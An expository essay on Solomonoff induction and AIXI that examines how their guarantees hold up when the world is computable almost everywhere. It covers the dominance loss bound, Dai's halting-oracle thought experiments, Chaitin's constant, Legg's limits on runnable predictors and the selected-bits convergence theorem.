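# How AI designs behave when their idealised assumptions fail in rare cases

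## What does it mean for an assumption to be almost always true?

In AI theory, an idealised design is a mathematical specification of an agent, together with proofs that the agent predicts or acts well. The proofs rest on assumptions about the world. The two best-known designs are Solomonoff induction, which only predicts, and AIXI, which also acts. Their main assumption is that the world is computable, meaning that a program that always finishes could calculate, to any desired accuracy, the odds of everything the agent will observe. Many researchers think our universe is computable, but nobody has shown this. Such a design could therefore end up in a world where its assumption holds nearly everywhere and fails in a few places, and the proofs do not cover such a world. Whether the design still works there depends partly on what "a few places" means, and the phrase has at least four meanings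 that are easy to confuse.

### Agents, environments and hypotheses

Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, describes an agent as a system that interacts with an environment in cycles. In each cycle the agent produces an action, and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. The environment is everything that determines these responses, so for a chess program it includes the rules, the opponent and the scoring. A history is the full record of the interaction so far, and a policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action for every history. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can over its lifetime. If the designer knew the environment exactly, they could find the best policy by searching through every possible policy, however long that took. Hutter remarks that assuming such knowledge is unrealistic and makes the whole problem trivial.

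A Bayesian learner in an unknown environment starts with a set of candidate hypotheses, called the hypothesis class. Each hypothesis assigns a probability to every possible next observation, given the history. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, compare this to passing an apartment block surrounded by police cars and thinking of a break-in, a murder and a drug raid, which do not all seem equally likely. Before any data arrive, every hypothesis gets some prior probability as its starting weight. Each observation then raises the weight of the hypotheses that gave it a high probability and lowers the weight of the rest. The learner predicts by taking the weighted average of all the hypotheses' forecasts.

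The update multiplies each hypothesis's probability, so a hypothesis that starts at zero stays there. Rathmanner and Hutter therefore require only that the class of hypotheses contain the true environment. The learning problem is realizable if it does and misspecified if it does not. Suppose someone thinks a coin lands heads either 50 or 70 per cent of the time, but the truth is 60. Their problem is misspecified, and no number of flips will add the missing option.

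### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a hypothesis class so broad that it seems to leave nothing out. Take a universal computer, one that can run any program, and feed it random bits from a fair coin. Some of these bit strings will happen to be programs that print something. The probability that the output begins with the string *x* is

$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*}2^{-\ell(p)}$$

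where *U* is the universal computer, the sum runs over the programs *p* whose output begins with *x* (leaving out any bits at the end that a program does not need), and ℓ(*p*) is the length of the program in bits. A 10-bit program contributes about a thousandth and a 20-bit program about a millionth, so simple explanations of the data count for more than complicated ones. The forecast for the next bit comes from dividing the probability of the longer string by that of the shorter one.

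Up to a constant factor, *M* is also a weighted mixture of all lower semicomputable hypotheses. A hypothesis is lower semicomputable if a program can approximate its probabilities from below, even if no one knows how close the approximation is at a given moment. These hypotheses are semimeasures, meaning that their probabilities may add up to less than one, because some programs stop producing output. The class includes every computable distribution and extends beyond them so that it also contains *M* itself.

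Hutter's AIXI adds actions and planning to this predictor. In cycle *k* it chooses

$$a_k=\arg\max_{a}\;\max_{p}\;\sum_{q}2^{-\ell(q)}\,V^{pq}_{k:m}$$

Here *q* ranges over the environment programs that reproduce everything the agent has perceived so far, and *p* ranges over the policies that agree with the agent's past actions and take action *a* next. *V* is the total reward that policy *p* would collect in environment *q* from now until a horizon *m*. AIXI takes the next action of the policy with the highest weighted reward. Hutter states that the agent needs to assume only that some computable distribution, which may be unknown, generates its environment.

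Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report co-written by Hutter, still list a computable environment among AIXI's core assumptions. They extend AIXI's optimality to all physically realisable environments by relying on the conjecture that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can simulate every physical process that uses finite resources. They describe the conjecture as widely accepted but not entirely undisputed, and mention the physicist Roger Penrose, who proposed that understanding consciousness may take new and possibly uncomputable physics. The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg is more reserved. Treating the class of computable environments as truly universal means holding that nature never produces anything uncomputable, a stance that Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, calls hard to evaluate.

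### What the convergence theorem covers

Solomonoff's classical theorem, from 1978, concerns data that come from some computable distribution μ. With probability one, the forecasts of *M* approach the true probabilities:

$$M(x_{t+1}\mid x_1\dots x_t)-\mu(x_{t+1}\mid x_1\dots x_t)\;\to\;0$$

If the data are the digits of π, the predictor becomes nearly certain of each next digit once it has seen enough of them. The phrase "with probability one" allows exceptions whose total probability is zero, such as a fair coin that lands heads forever. In that case the predictor would become nearly certain of heads, even though the true probability would still be one half.

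The proof depends on the prior weight of μ. The mixture always assigns the data at least the probability that μ assigns them, multiplied by that weight, and this puts a finite bound on the total expected error. The smaller the weight, the higher the bound. An uncomputable μ has no finite program, so its weight is zero and the bound becomes infinite. Rathmanner and Hutter point out that one could formally add all the uncomputable environments to the class without changing any forecasts, because each would have weight zero. For data from an uncomputable μ, the theorem guarantees neither that the predictor succeeds nor that it fails.

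Randomness does not break the assumption, because the assumption concerns the distribution behind the data. For example, a world might follow strict rules except in one region, where a fair coin decides what the agent sees. Almost every infinite sequence of flips is one that no program can print. But the distribution of the flips is easy to compute, because every string of *t* flips has probability 2⁻ᵗ. Sterkenburg uses this distribution to illustrate a probability measure. In the coin-flip region, the forecasts of *M* settle at one half, and no forecaster could do better. The same is true of loaded dice, and of any mixture of rules and noise whose odds a program can calculate.

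### The halting problem

An exception region, the set of situations where a design's assumption is false, requires a more unusual source than coin flips. The usual example comes from the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will eventually finish or run for ever on a given input. Running the program settles the question only if it finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer correctly in every case.

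To prove this, suppose a program *H* could always tell whether a program finishes on a given input. Then someone could write a second program, *D*, that takes the text of any program and uses *H* to find out whether that program finishes when it runs on its own text. *D* then loops for ever if the answer is "finishes" and stops if the answer is "runs for ever". When *D* runs on its own text, *H*'s answer about *D* is therefore wrong either way, so *H* cannot exist.

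No computable distribution would describe a physical device that answered every such question correctly. In *is induction unformalizable?*, a mailing list post, Dai (2005) imagined aliens who sell such devices as sealed boxes. Human scientists test a sample and find no fault, but the AI that guards Earth against interstellar fraud forbids the purchase. Its prior covers only computable worlds, so it gives the box probability zero and concludes that the correct answers must be luck. Dai concluded that such a prior fails to capture what people ordinarily mean by learning from experience. He added that widening the class to include more powerful machines doesn't solve the problem, since each class gives probability zero to machines stronger than its own.

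The forum post *solomonoff induction still works if the universe is ...* replies by treating the hypotheses as possible maps of the world rather than possible worlds. The class of hypotheses contains every systematic method of reasoning, so the predictor should do as well as people could even in an uncomputable universe. This seems right for forecasting, and bounds on the predictor's total loss support it. But it does not quite answer Dai's complaint, which was about what a learner can come to believe, because a learner might forecast tolerably well without having a true hypothesis.

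The few thousand correct replies in Dai's story do not strictly violate the assumption, since a program could have any finite list of answers written into it. The assumption fails because the supply of questions is unlimited. As the record grows, the shortest program that reproduces it also grows without limit, so no single hypothesis in the class stays correct forever.

### An assumption about the agent

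AIXI's second idealisation concerns the agent's computing power, not its environment. Hutter assumes unlimited computational resources, and AIXI needs them because its formula ranges over all programs, including ones that never finish. Any machine that could be built violates this assumption in every cycle and every environment, so it makes no sense to ask how rarely the assumption fails. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, a research programme for a mathematical theory of agents, lists the need for unlimited computation first among AIXI's problems. Hutter's modified version, AIXI*tl*, considers only programs up to a length *l* and a running time *t*, but still needs on the order of *t* · 2ˡ steps. For programs of up to 100 bits, that is about 10³⁰ · *t* steps.

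More hardware would not fully close the gap. Sterkenburg gives a simple form of an argument from Hilary Putnam. For any predictor that a computer can run, there is a program that calculates the predictor's probabilities for the next bit at each step, then prints a bit to which the predictor gave no more than one half. The resulting sequence is computable, yet the predictor never converges on it. A runnable predictor therefore lacks the classical guarantee even in a fully computable world. The two idealisations are connected only where the world contains the agent itself or others like it, because AIXI is uncomputable and so lies outside its own hypothesis class. Of the two, the assumption about the world is the one that can be almost always true.

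### Four ways for the exceptions to be small

Suppose that Dai's box exists in one shop in one town, and someone calls it a small exception. They may mean that people rarely use it. To measure how small the exception is in this first sense, we choose some reference behaviour, such as that of the people whose records make up a training set, and calculate the share of their decisions that involve the exception region. That share might be one in a million, but the figure may not hold for an agent that behaves differently.

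An assumption can also be slightly wrong everywhere. The post *Two Questions about Solomonoff Induction* describes a coin whose chance of heads is an uncomputable number, one whose decimals no program can list. The computability assumption is then false at every flip. But the class of computable hypotheses includes coins with rational odds arbitrarily close to the true value, so some hypothesis is off by less than a billionth each time. An agent cannot avoid the situations where such an error occurs, because it occurs everywhere. In the post's second case, by contrast, a fair coin supplies the bits at odd positions and an adversary picks the bits at even positions in an uncomputable way. The exceptions make up half the sequence, but they are confined to the even positions.

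For an agent that acts, a more informative measure is the reach probability, which is the chance that an agent following a given policy enters the exception region. It depends on the policy, so it can change completely even when the world stays the same. An agent that delivers parcels may pass the shop for years without going in, but one that is rewarded for settling hard mathematical questions has a reason to go in every day. What an agent learns under one policy also may not transfer to another. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) notes that AIXI learns to predict correctly only on its own policy, so it isn't guaranteed to learn the value of actions it doesn't take. A long record of staying out of the shop is therefore weak evidence about what would happen inside.

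Finally, the exceptions may be small in the sense that little depends on them. Rathmanner and Hutter observe that some wrong predictions are worse than others, and give the example of a test that puts a patient's chance of cancer at 10 per cent. Suppose a missed cancer counts as a loss of 1 and needless treatment as a loss of 0.01. The expected loss is 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 from treating the patient and 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 from not treating, so it is right to treat even though the patient probably doesn't have cancer. Similarly, an agent could misjudge the box in the shop daily without much harm if the box settles one-dollar bets, but a single error may do serious harm if the box's answers control the shutdown of a power station.

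An exception can be rare in one of these senses but not in another. A region that an agent enters with a probability of one in a million, at a loss of ten million, has an expected loss of ten, while a region that it enters half the time, at a loss of one, has an expected loss of a half. Whether a design survives rare violations of its assumption therefore depends on which sense of "rare" we mean. Pure prediction is the simplest case, because a forecaster that only observes has no influence over what it will see next, so the data alone determine how often exceptions occur.

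## How much does a predictor lose when parts of its world are uncomputable?

If the true source of the data lies outside the hypothesis class, Solomonoff's theorem no longer guarantees that the forecasts approach the true probabilities. But on any data, a Bayesian mixture's total loss still exceeds that of each hypothesis in its class by at most a fixed number of bits. So if some hypothesis in the class is right nearly everywhere, the mixture cannot do much worse than that hypothesis.

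### The dominance bound

Under log loss, a forecaster loses 1 bit if it gave probability 1/2 to what happened, 2 bits if it gave 1/4, nothing if it gave 1, and infinitely many bits if it gave 0. The probability it gives to a whole string *x* is the product of the probabilities it gives to each symbol in turn, so its total loss on *x* is minus the base-two logarithm of that product.

Suppose a mixture ξ combines hypotheses ν₁, ν₂ and so on, with prior weights *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on. No term of the sum is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any single term:

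$$\xi(x)=\sum_i w_i\,\nu_i(x)\;\ge\;w_k\,\nu_k(x)$$

Taking minus the logarithm of both sides, and writing *L* for total loss, gives

$$L_\xi(x)\;\le\;L_{\nu_k}(x)+\log_2\frac{1}{w_k}$$

If a mixture gives a hypothesis a prior weight of about one in a million, its total log loss exceeds that hypothesis's by at most about 20 bits, or 0.00002 bits per forecast over a million forecasts. Sterkenburg states this bound for every finite sequence, and the proof assumes nothing about the source, which may be a program, a coin or an uncomputable device. Solomonoff's *M* is such a mixture up to a constant factor, and its hypotheses include every computable method of forecasting.

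A second version of the bound concerns averages. Let a source μ, which may lie outside the class, produce *n* bits. The Kullback-Leibler divergence *D*ₙ(μ‖ξ) is the number of extra bits that ξ loses on average, compared with a forecaster who knows μ. Replacing ξ(*x*) by the smaller quantity *w*ν(*x*) gives

$$D_n(\mu\,\|\,\xi)=\mathbb{E}_\mu\!\left[\log_2\frac{\mu(x)}{\xi(x)}\right]\;\le\;\log_2\frac{1}{w}+D_n(\mu\,\|\,\nu)$$

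The first term on the right is larger when ν has a lower prior weight, and the second measures how badly ν fits the true source. If μ belongs to the class, we can choose ν = μ and the second term vanishes. *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* derives the remaining bound for any such class, whatever form its hypotheses take. If μ lies outside the class, the second term usually grows with *n*. But the inequality holds for every ν, so we can use whichever hypothesis makes the sum smallest, perhaps a crude one for short sequences and a more accurate one for long ones.

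For a coin whose chance of heads is an uncomputable number, the loss grows very slowly with the number of flips. Laplace's rule, which is computable, gives heads a probability of (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2) after *k* heads in *n* flips. On any sequence of *n* flips, it loses at most log₂(*n* + 1) bits more than the best fixed chance of heads, even if we choose that chance after seeing the flips. For 10,000 flips this is 13.3 bits. The mixture loses at most this much plus a constant that depends on the weight it gives the rule, so an assumption that is slightly wrong at every step adds almost no loss.

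### Ten thousand bits with a hundred exceptions

Exceptions confined to a few places can cause a predictor larger losses. Suppose a sequence of 10,000 bits follows a simple rule except at 100 positions.

In the easier case, the exceptions fall at regular positions, such as every hundredth bit, and only their values are unpredictable. For a sequence of 10,000 bits, a hypothesis ν can then assign probability 1 to the bit the rule gives at the 9,900 ordinary positions, and probability 1/2 to each value at the other 100. Its total loss is 100 bits. If the program for ν has a weight of 2⁻⁵⁰, the mixture loses at most 150 bits.

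In the harder case, the rule breaks at positions that nobody can foresee, and each break flips the bit that the rule predicts. Now ν has to allow for a break at every step. If it gives the rule's bit a probability of 99 per cent each time, it loses 0.0145 bits at each ordinary position and 6.64 bits at each exception, for a total of about 808 bits. Nearly all of this is the cost of not knowing where the exceptions are, since it takes about 803 bits just to specify which 100 positions out of 10,000 they occupy. The total also depends on how firmly ν relies on the rule:

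| Probability given to the rule's bit | Loss at the 9,900 ordinary positions | Loss at the 100 exceptions | Total loss in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,505 | 332 | 1,837 |
| 99% | 144 | 664 | 808 |
| 99.9% | 14 | 997 | 1,011 |
| 99.9999% | 0.01 | 1,993 | 1,993 |
| 100% | 0 | infinite | infinite |

A hypothesis that allows no exceptions drops to probability zero at the first exception, and no later evidence can raise it. The mixture can still predict because its class also contains hypotheses that allow exceptions. A learner whose class contained only strict rules would have no hypotheses left to predict with.

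The 1 per cent figure doesn't have to be built into the tolerant hypothesis. The hypothesis can instead apply Laplace's rule of succession to the record of whether the rule has held, which adds at most 13.3 bits and brings the total to about 821. Including another 200 bits for the weight of a program that does this, the mixture loses at most about 1,021 bits, or a tenth of a bit per step, compared with 10,000 bits for guessing one half throughout.

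### When the losses fall

The bound limits how much more the mixture can lose than ν in total, but not when the loss occurs. A bound of 20 bits allows 20 forecasts that each lose one bit more than ν, or a single forecast that gives one chance in a million to an outcome to which ν gave probability 1. If the mixture has done better than ν for a while and its total loss is 300 bits lower, it can lose 320 bits more than ν on later steps without violating the bound. The bound therefore doesn't establish whether the forecasts at the orderly positions settle down, and it allows bad forecasts at moments when much depends on them. Sterkenburg notes that it is too strong to hope that the mixture converges on every sequence where some hypothesis does.

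The guarantee also depends on log loss. In the mailing-list discussion *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*, Dai (2009) imagined a being that can compute Solomonoff's forecasts and always supplies the bit they make less likely. If we turn each forecast into a guess of the more likely bit, the predictor is wrong every time. The rule "always guess 0" is right infinitely often, so its lead over the predictor in correct guesses grows without limit.

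The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky replied to Dai that the proofs concern probabilities, and that he expected the forecasts in such a world to approach one half. The dominance bound confirms his expectation. Each forecast assigns the actual bit a probability of at most one half, so it loses at least 1 bit. A fair-coin hypothesis loses exactly 1 bit per step, and the mixture's total loss can exceed that hypothesis's total by at most a constant. The excess over 1 bit per step must therefore shrink towards zero, so the forecasts approach one half.

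But a gambler who stakes a dollar at even odds on the bit to which the predictor gives the higher probability would still lose 10,000 dollars in 10,000 rounds. Someone who always bet on 0 would roughly break even over a long run, because a lasting surplus of either bit would let a biased-coin hypothesis, and therefore the mixture, lose less than 1 bit per step. Yudkowsky objected that such an environment amounts to an adversary strictly more intelligent than the predictor. This is a reason to think the case is unusual, but it does not restore the guarantee. In *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction*, Hutter bounds the total loss when a forecaster chooses actions and the loss from each action depends on the outcome, but he assumes that the true source belongs to the class.

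### Hypotheses as methods of reasoning

The bound holds in any world, but only against competing forecasters that are computable. Yudkowsky pointed out in his exchange with Dai that if a person's attempts to reason about the universe are computable, the mixture already contains them, even when the person is reasoning about something uncomputable. Christopher King later built a fuller defence of Solomonoff induction on this point, treating the hypotheses as maps rather than possible worlds. People usually justify the computable class by claiming that a program could simulate anything in nature. King instead relies on Turing's original and much safer claim that a program can carry out any purely mechanical procedure.

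King's example is an orb floating in the solar system that emits the binary digits of Chaitin's constant. This is the probability that a universal computer eventually stops when given random bits as its program, where no valid program may be the beginning of another. The first *n* digits are enough to solve the halting problem for every program of up to *n* bits. We run all programs side by side and add 2^(−length) for each one that stops, until the total reaches the value given by those *n* digits. Any program of up to *n* bits that is still running will never stop, because adding its share would push the total above the constant. Since no program can solve the halting problem in general, none can print all the digits, and any computable forecaster eventually predicts them no better than coin flips.

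Suppose a man calculates the first two decimal digits of Chaitin's constant, finds that they match the orb's, and concludes that the orb is producing the constant. Random digits would match one time in a hundred, so a Solomonoff predictor that expected random digits has lost about 6.6 bits. The man has no further advantage in predicting the orb, because he can't calculate the later digits either. He might instead use the digits already on record to predict which theorems mathematicians will prove, but his method for doing so is a mechanical procedure, so it is among the predictor's hypotheses too.

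The predictor can learn that an orb's output matches another part of the world, even though it can't compute that output. For example, two orbs might emit the same 5,000 bits, with the first always slightly ahead. No program can forecast the first orb, but a very short program can predict the second by copying the first. This copying hypothesis loses 5,000 bits in total, whereas treating the orbs as independent coins would lose 10,000. The mixture's total loss is within a constant of the copying hypothesis's. A single orb is less useful to the predictor, because its hypotheses have unlimited time and can already run any program that halts.

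I think this answers the objection that the mixture must ignore uncomputable things, but the guarantee is only relative to computable methods. If they all do badly in some world, the mixture may do badly too. On the digits of Chaitin's constant alone, it loses about 1 bit per step, the same as guessing. The bound is useful in the 10,000-bit example because the exceptions are few enough for some computable method to do well. The constant in the bound can also be large. If it took a billion bits to write a physicist's way of reasoning as a program, the mixture could lose a billion bits more than the physicist, and the bound would be useless over 10,000 forecasts.

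Sterkenburg compares this kind of defence with the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's case for induction, which is that we cannot prove induction will succeed, but perhaps we can show that it succeeds whenever any method does. In the discussion Dai started, Abram Demski replied to Yudkowsky that some uncomputable distributions dominate Solomonoff's, so Solomonoff's is not the only one that beats every computable rival.

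A different reply challenges the premise that human reasoning is computable. The evidence that brains follow computable laws comes from the same physics that is in doubt here, and a world with uncomputable processes might have brains that use them. Dai accepted that a computable person could not beat the mixture in a prediction game, but asked what would happen if people augmented themselves with uncomputable physics and so acquired an uncomputable prior. King answers by treating any uncomputable intuition as part of the environment, which the predictor can learn to exploit. This works if the person announces a guess before each bit arrives, because the mixture can learn to copy it, but not if the person keeps the guess private. Likewise, a forecaster that can consult a halting oracle, such as the box in Dai's story, may outperform one that can't by an unlimited margin.

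### Dai's objection to any formal prior

Even if the mixture forecasts as well as any person, it may fail to capture what we mean by learning from experience. Dai supported this complaint with an argument based on Berry's paradox, which concerns phrases such as "the smallest integer that nobody can define in under twenty words". Let *P* be any probability distribution over strings, and let *N* be a vast number with a short name. Let *x* be the first string, in some standard order, to which *P* gives a probability below 1/*N*. The previous sentence is a short description of *x*, so a prior that favours simple things should give *x* a reasonable probability, but by construction *P* does not. Since *P* was arbitrary, no prior gives a reasonable probability to every string that has a short description.

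Measuring complexity in a richer language does not solve the problem. In his original 2005 post, Dai considered using the length of a description in set theory, which can describe far more than programs can. That prior still assigns probability zero to a device that decides the truth of every statement in set theory, because set theory has no finite description of the device. *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, a later forum post, derives the same difficulty from Alfred Tarski's theorem that a sufficiently strong formal language cannot define its own truth.

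The phrase picking out *x* is arguably not a description in Solomonoff's sense, because no program can use it to find *x*. For this reason, a commenter on the post asked why *x* should have a higher probability at all. The reply was that we cannot be sure physics rules out a device that finds *x* and shows it to us. If such a device is possible, a prior that gives its output almost no probability includes an assumption about physics.

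The argument is weak for log loss, however. Solomonoff's mixture contains the fair coin, so it gives every string of *n* bits a probability of at least 2⁻ⁿ, up to a constant factor. A string with a probability below 1/*N* must therefore have roughly log₂*N* bits or more. Dai sets *N* to 3↑↑↑3, a tower of exponents trillions of levels high, so nobody could ever read the string. A small enough *N* would make the string readable, but the mixture's loss on it would exceed a fair coin's by at most a constant.

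The objection therefore applies much more to the mixture's beliefs than to its score. *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* leaves open whether an AI that approximated Solomonoff induction would do as well as any other agent we might build, despite lacking what we would regard as correct beliefs. For prediction under log loss, the dominance bound comes close to guaranteeing this for the ideal mixture, but the bound does not carry over to an approximation.

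### Predictors that a computer can run

The ideal mixture is uncomputable, and a computable replacement can fail even in a fully computable world. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, worked out how complicated such a replacement would have to be. He allowed the predictor unlimited time and memory, and counted it as having learned a sequence if it predicted every bit correctly from some point on.

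Putnam's argument gives, for any runnable predictor, a computable sequence that it never learns. Legg adds that this sequence is at most a constant number of bits more complex than the predictor. So a predictor that can learn every sequence with a program of up to *n* bits must itself be at least about *n* bits long, however much time it has to run.

Predictors of nearly this minimum length exist. Legg builds one that stores a single number *h*, the count of programs of up to *n* bits that print forever. To forecast the next bit, the predictor runs all the programs of up to *n* bits in parallel until *h* of them have printed far enough, then follows one that agrees with the data. Eventually only the *h* endless programs print far enough, and enough data rules out those whose output differs from the sequence. However, no general method can compute *h*.

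Legg proves that for any consistent formal system rich enough to express the claim, there is a value of *n* beyond which the system cannot prove that any particular predictor has this power. If it could, a short program could search through all the system's proofs and print the first predictor certified to have this power. That is impossible, because the program would be a short description of the predictor, and predictors this powerful have no short description. Legg puts the threshold at around *n* = 1,000 for reasonable choices of formal system and computer.

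The sequences that simple predictors fail to learn are extremely slow to compute, so these results are less discouraging than they sound. One fixed, simple predictor learns every sequence for which some program produces the first *n* bits in fewer than 2ⁿ steps, for all large *n*. To predict the 101st bit, however, it runs every program of up to 100 bits for 2¹⁰¹ steps each, or about 10⁶¹ steps in total, so it is hardly practical.

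*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth 2022) argues that approximation also undermines a standard defence of the theory. The Solomonoff prior depends on the choice of universal computer, because a program that is short in one language may be long in another. In a contrived enough language, ten zeros followed by endless ones are simpler than endless zeros. Defenders reply that any two universal computers' priors dominate each other, so their forecasts almost surely converge. When critics say that nobody can compute these priors, defenders point to computable approximations.

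Neth shows that the two replies are incompatible. Every computable probability distribution gives probability zero to some computable sequence, and two approximations may exclude different sequences. They then have no mutual bound, and can move towards complete disagreement as evidence accumulates. For example, one forecaster might give 0 and 1 equal probability at every bit, while another is certain that every bit will be 0. On 10,000 zeros, the first loses 10,000 bits and the second loses none, but a single 1 gives the second an infinite loss.

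Neth points out that requiring all approximations to exclude the same sequences would build in an assumption about the world that goes beyond computability. He also considers whether an agent might hold the true Solomonoff prior and use approximations only to report it. He doubts that a physical agent could hold such a prior, since such an agent seems able to represent and act on only a computable one.

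The dominance bound still holds, because it applies to any mixture, including one that a computer can run. Suppose a designer lists 1,000 computable forecasters and gives them equal weights. The mixture then loses at most 10 bits more than the best of them. If one of them gives the rule in the 10,000-bit example a probability of 99 per cent, the mixture loses at most 818 bits. This limit is the same whether the exceptions come from an uncomputable device or from an ordinary program that the designer left off the list. However, the bound guarantees good predictions only if some forecaster on the list predicts well, so Sterkenburg advises designers to think hard about their learner's assumptions instead of trying to approximate a universal learner.

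## Does it still learn the orderly part when the rest follows no rule?

The dominance bound limits a mixture's total loss, but it still allows bad forecasts at the orderly positions if the mixture has done well enough elsewhere. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, asked whether this can happen. In their example, the odd-numbered bits are arbitrary and each even-numbered bit copies the one before it, as in 00 11 11 00 11. They remark that any child would soon predict the even bits. But the classical convergence theorem does not apply if no program can calculate the probabilities of the odd bits.

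The motivating problem was online classification. A learner sees an image of a character, guesses which character it is, finds out the right answer and moves on to the next image. If we write the images and labels one after another, the task becomes predicting a single sequence in which only the label predictions matter. A fairly simple rule probably links each image to its label, but the images themselves may not come from any simple, or even computable, distribution.

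As with the two orbs, the class contains a hypothesis that treats the odd bits as coin flips and copies them at the even positions. Comparing the mixture with this hypothesis doesn't show whether the mixture learns to predict the even bits, because the mixture's better predictions at the odd positions may offset equally large losses at the even ones. A more useful comparison would be with a predictor that copies at the even positions and repeats the mixture's own forecasts at the odd ones, so that the two could differ only at the even positions. However, this predictor is outside the hypothesis class, because no program can approximate its probabilities from below.

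### Normalisation

After a history *x*, the plain mixture gives the next bit *b* a probability of *M*(*xb*)/*M*(*x*). Since *M* is a semimeasure, the probabilities of 0 and 1 add up to less than one. Solomonoff's remedy, called normalisation, is to divide by the combined weight of the two continuations:

$$M_{\text{norm}}(b\mid x)=\frac{M(xb)}{M(x0)+M(x1)}$$

Suppose *M* gives 0 a probability of 60 per cent and 1 a probability of 10 per cent, and the other 30 per cent belongs to programs that print nothing further. The normalised forecasts are then about 86 and 14 per cent. Normalising in effect amounts to assuming that another bit will come.

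Solomonoff's method is one of several ways to turn a semimeasure into a full probability measure, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) defines a second alongside it. Lattimore and colleagues consider Solomonoff's the most attractive. It also makes prediction no harder, since a program can approximate the forecasts only in the limit, with or without it. The choice of method had seldom mattered before their paper, but their main theorem depends on it.

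The theorem concerns a program *f* that finishes on every possible history and returns 0, 1 or "no forecast". Suppose that on the actual sequence ω, *f* gives infinitely many forecasts and all of them are right. Then at the positions *n*₁, *n*₂, … where *f* gives a forecast,

$$M_{\text{norm}}(\omega_{n_i}\mid \omega_1\dots\omega_{n_i-1})\;\to\;1$$

In the copying example, *f* returns the latest bit after an odd number of bits and "no forecast" after an even number. The theorem places no condition on the bits that *f* does not forecast, which in other cases could make up 999 of every 1,000. It also holds for every individual sequence, whereas Solomonoff's classical theorem holds only with probability one.

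### Why the wrong bit loses its weight

The proof compares two probabilities for a string *x*. One is *M*(*x*), the chance that a random program's output begins with *x*. The other, written **m**(*x*), is the chance that a random program prints exactly *x* and then halts, on a computer where no valid program is the beginning of another. The argument has four steps:

1. Run all programs side by side and compare their outputs with *f*. When a program prints a bit that contradicts *f*, cut off its output just after that bit. A computer can do this because *f* always finishes.
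2. Each of these programs now prints a single finite string and halts, so its weight counts towards **m**. For the true history followed by the wrong bit, *M* is therefore at most a constant times **m**.
3. Changing the last bit of a string changes the length of its shortest program by at most a constant. So **m** gives the string with the wrong last bit about the same probability as the string with the right one, up to a constant factor.
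4. The normalised probability of the wrong bit is therefore at most a constant times **m**(*x*)/*M*(*x*), where *x* is the true sequence up to and including the right bit. By a lemma of Lempp, Miller, Ng and Turetsky, this ratio tends to 0 along every infinite sequence.

The wrong bit's probability therefore tends to 0. (The last line of the printed proof gives the limit as 1, which is a misprint.)

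The lemma is easiest to see for a sequence of endless zeros. One short program prints zeros for ever, so *M* never falls below a fixed positive value. A program that halts after exactly *n* zeros has to specify *n*, which takes more bits as *n* grows, so **m** shrinks towards zero. The lemma also holds for every other sequence, including uncomputable ones.

But the lemma comes from an unpublished 2010 note. Andreev and Kumok (2014) report the result in *The sum $2^{KM(x)-K(x)}$ over all prefixes x of some binary sequence* and thank Miller for a copy of the note. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026) could not find a public version. In *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, they prove by another method that the squares of the wrong bit's normalised probabilities have a finite sum. These probabilities must then tend to zero, so the theorem no longer depends on the note.

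### How the plain mixture fails

Without normalisation, the mixture can fail even on the copying example. Lattimore and colleagues construct a copying sequence on which *M*'s probability for the right even bit does not converge to 1, because it is below some fixed level less than 1 at infinitely many even positions.

The construction uses strings after which most programs stop producing output. It takes a number *n*, starts with an empty string *z*, and computes better and better lower bounds on *M*. Whenever these bounds show that one of the two possible next bits has a weight above 2⁻ⁿ, it adds the opposite bit to *z*. Each addition excludes more than 2⁻ⁿ of the weight, so the additions stop after fewer than 2ⁿ steps. Each of the two continuations of the final *z* then has a weight of at most 2⁻ⁿ. But *z* itself has a weight of at least about 1/*n*², up to a constant factor, because a program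 can print it given only *n*. For *n* = 30, the two continuations together have at most two billionths of the total weight, while *z* has about a thousandth, up to that factor.

Almost all the weight of *z* therefore comes from programs that print *z* and nothing more. The program that builds *z* is one of them, because after the last bit it searches forever for another continuation above the threshold. To get a copying sequence, we join such strings for increasing *n*, chosen so that the leak persists, and print every bit twice. For each program that stops printing after *z*, a slightly longer program prints the doubled version but stops just before the second copy of the last bit. Probability therefore keeps leaking away at even positions.

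However, the lost probability goes to silence rather than to the wrong bit. At a bad position, *M* might give the right bit 60 per cent, the wrong bit 0.1 per cent and silence the rest. The normalised theorem implies that the wrong bit's weight becomes negligible compared with the right bit's, and Lattimore and colleagues add that the right bit's probability always exceeds some positive constant. Someone who guesses the likelier bit makes the same guesses with *M* as with its normalised version.

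Under log loss, a forecast of 60 per cent for the right bit gives a loss of 0.74 bits, and infinitely many such losses add up to an infinite total. This doesn't violate the dominance bound, because the mixture makes up for these losses by predicting the odd positions better than chance. Bauwens and Kuznetsov, who define *M* more broadly, think this failure occurs for some universal mixtures but not all.

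### Exceptions must be marked in advance

The theorem covers an exception region only if a program can tell from the history, before the next bit arrives, that the bit may be an exception. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) express this in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* by requiring the orderly positions to be "recursively checkable".

Suppose the 10,000-bit example continues for ever. If the exceptions fall at every hundredth bit, *f* can return "no forecast" there, and the normalised mixture becomes nearly certain of the right bit everywhere else, however the exceptional bits arise. The sealed box in Dai's story is also an exception marked in advance if the record always shows the shop door before the box gives an answer. But if the rule keeps breaking at positions that nobody can foresee, *f* makes a wrong forecast at each break, and the theorem does not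 apply, however rare the breaks are. It covers marked exceptions that fill half the sequence, but not an endless series of unmarked ones that occur once in a million bits.

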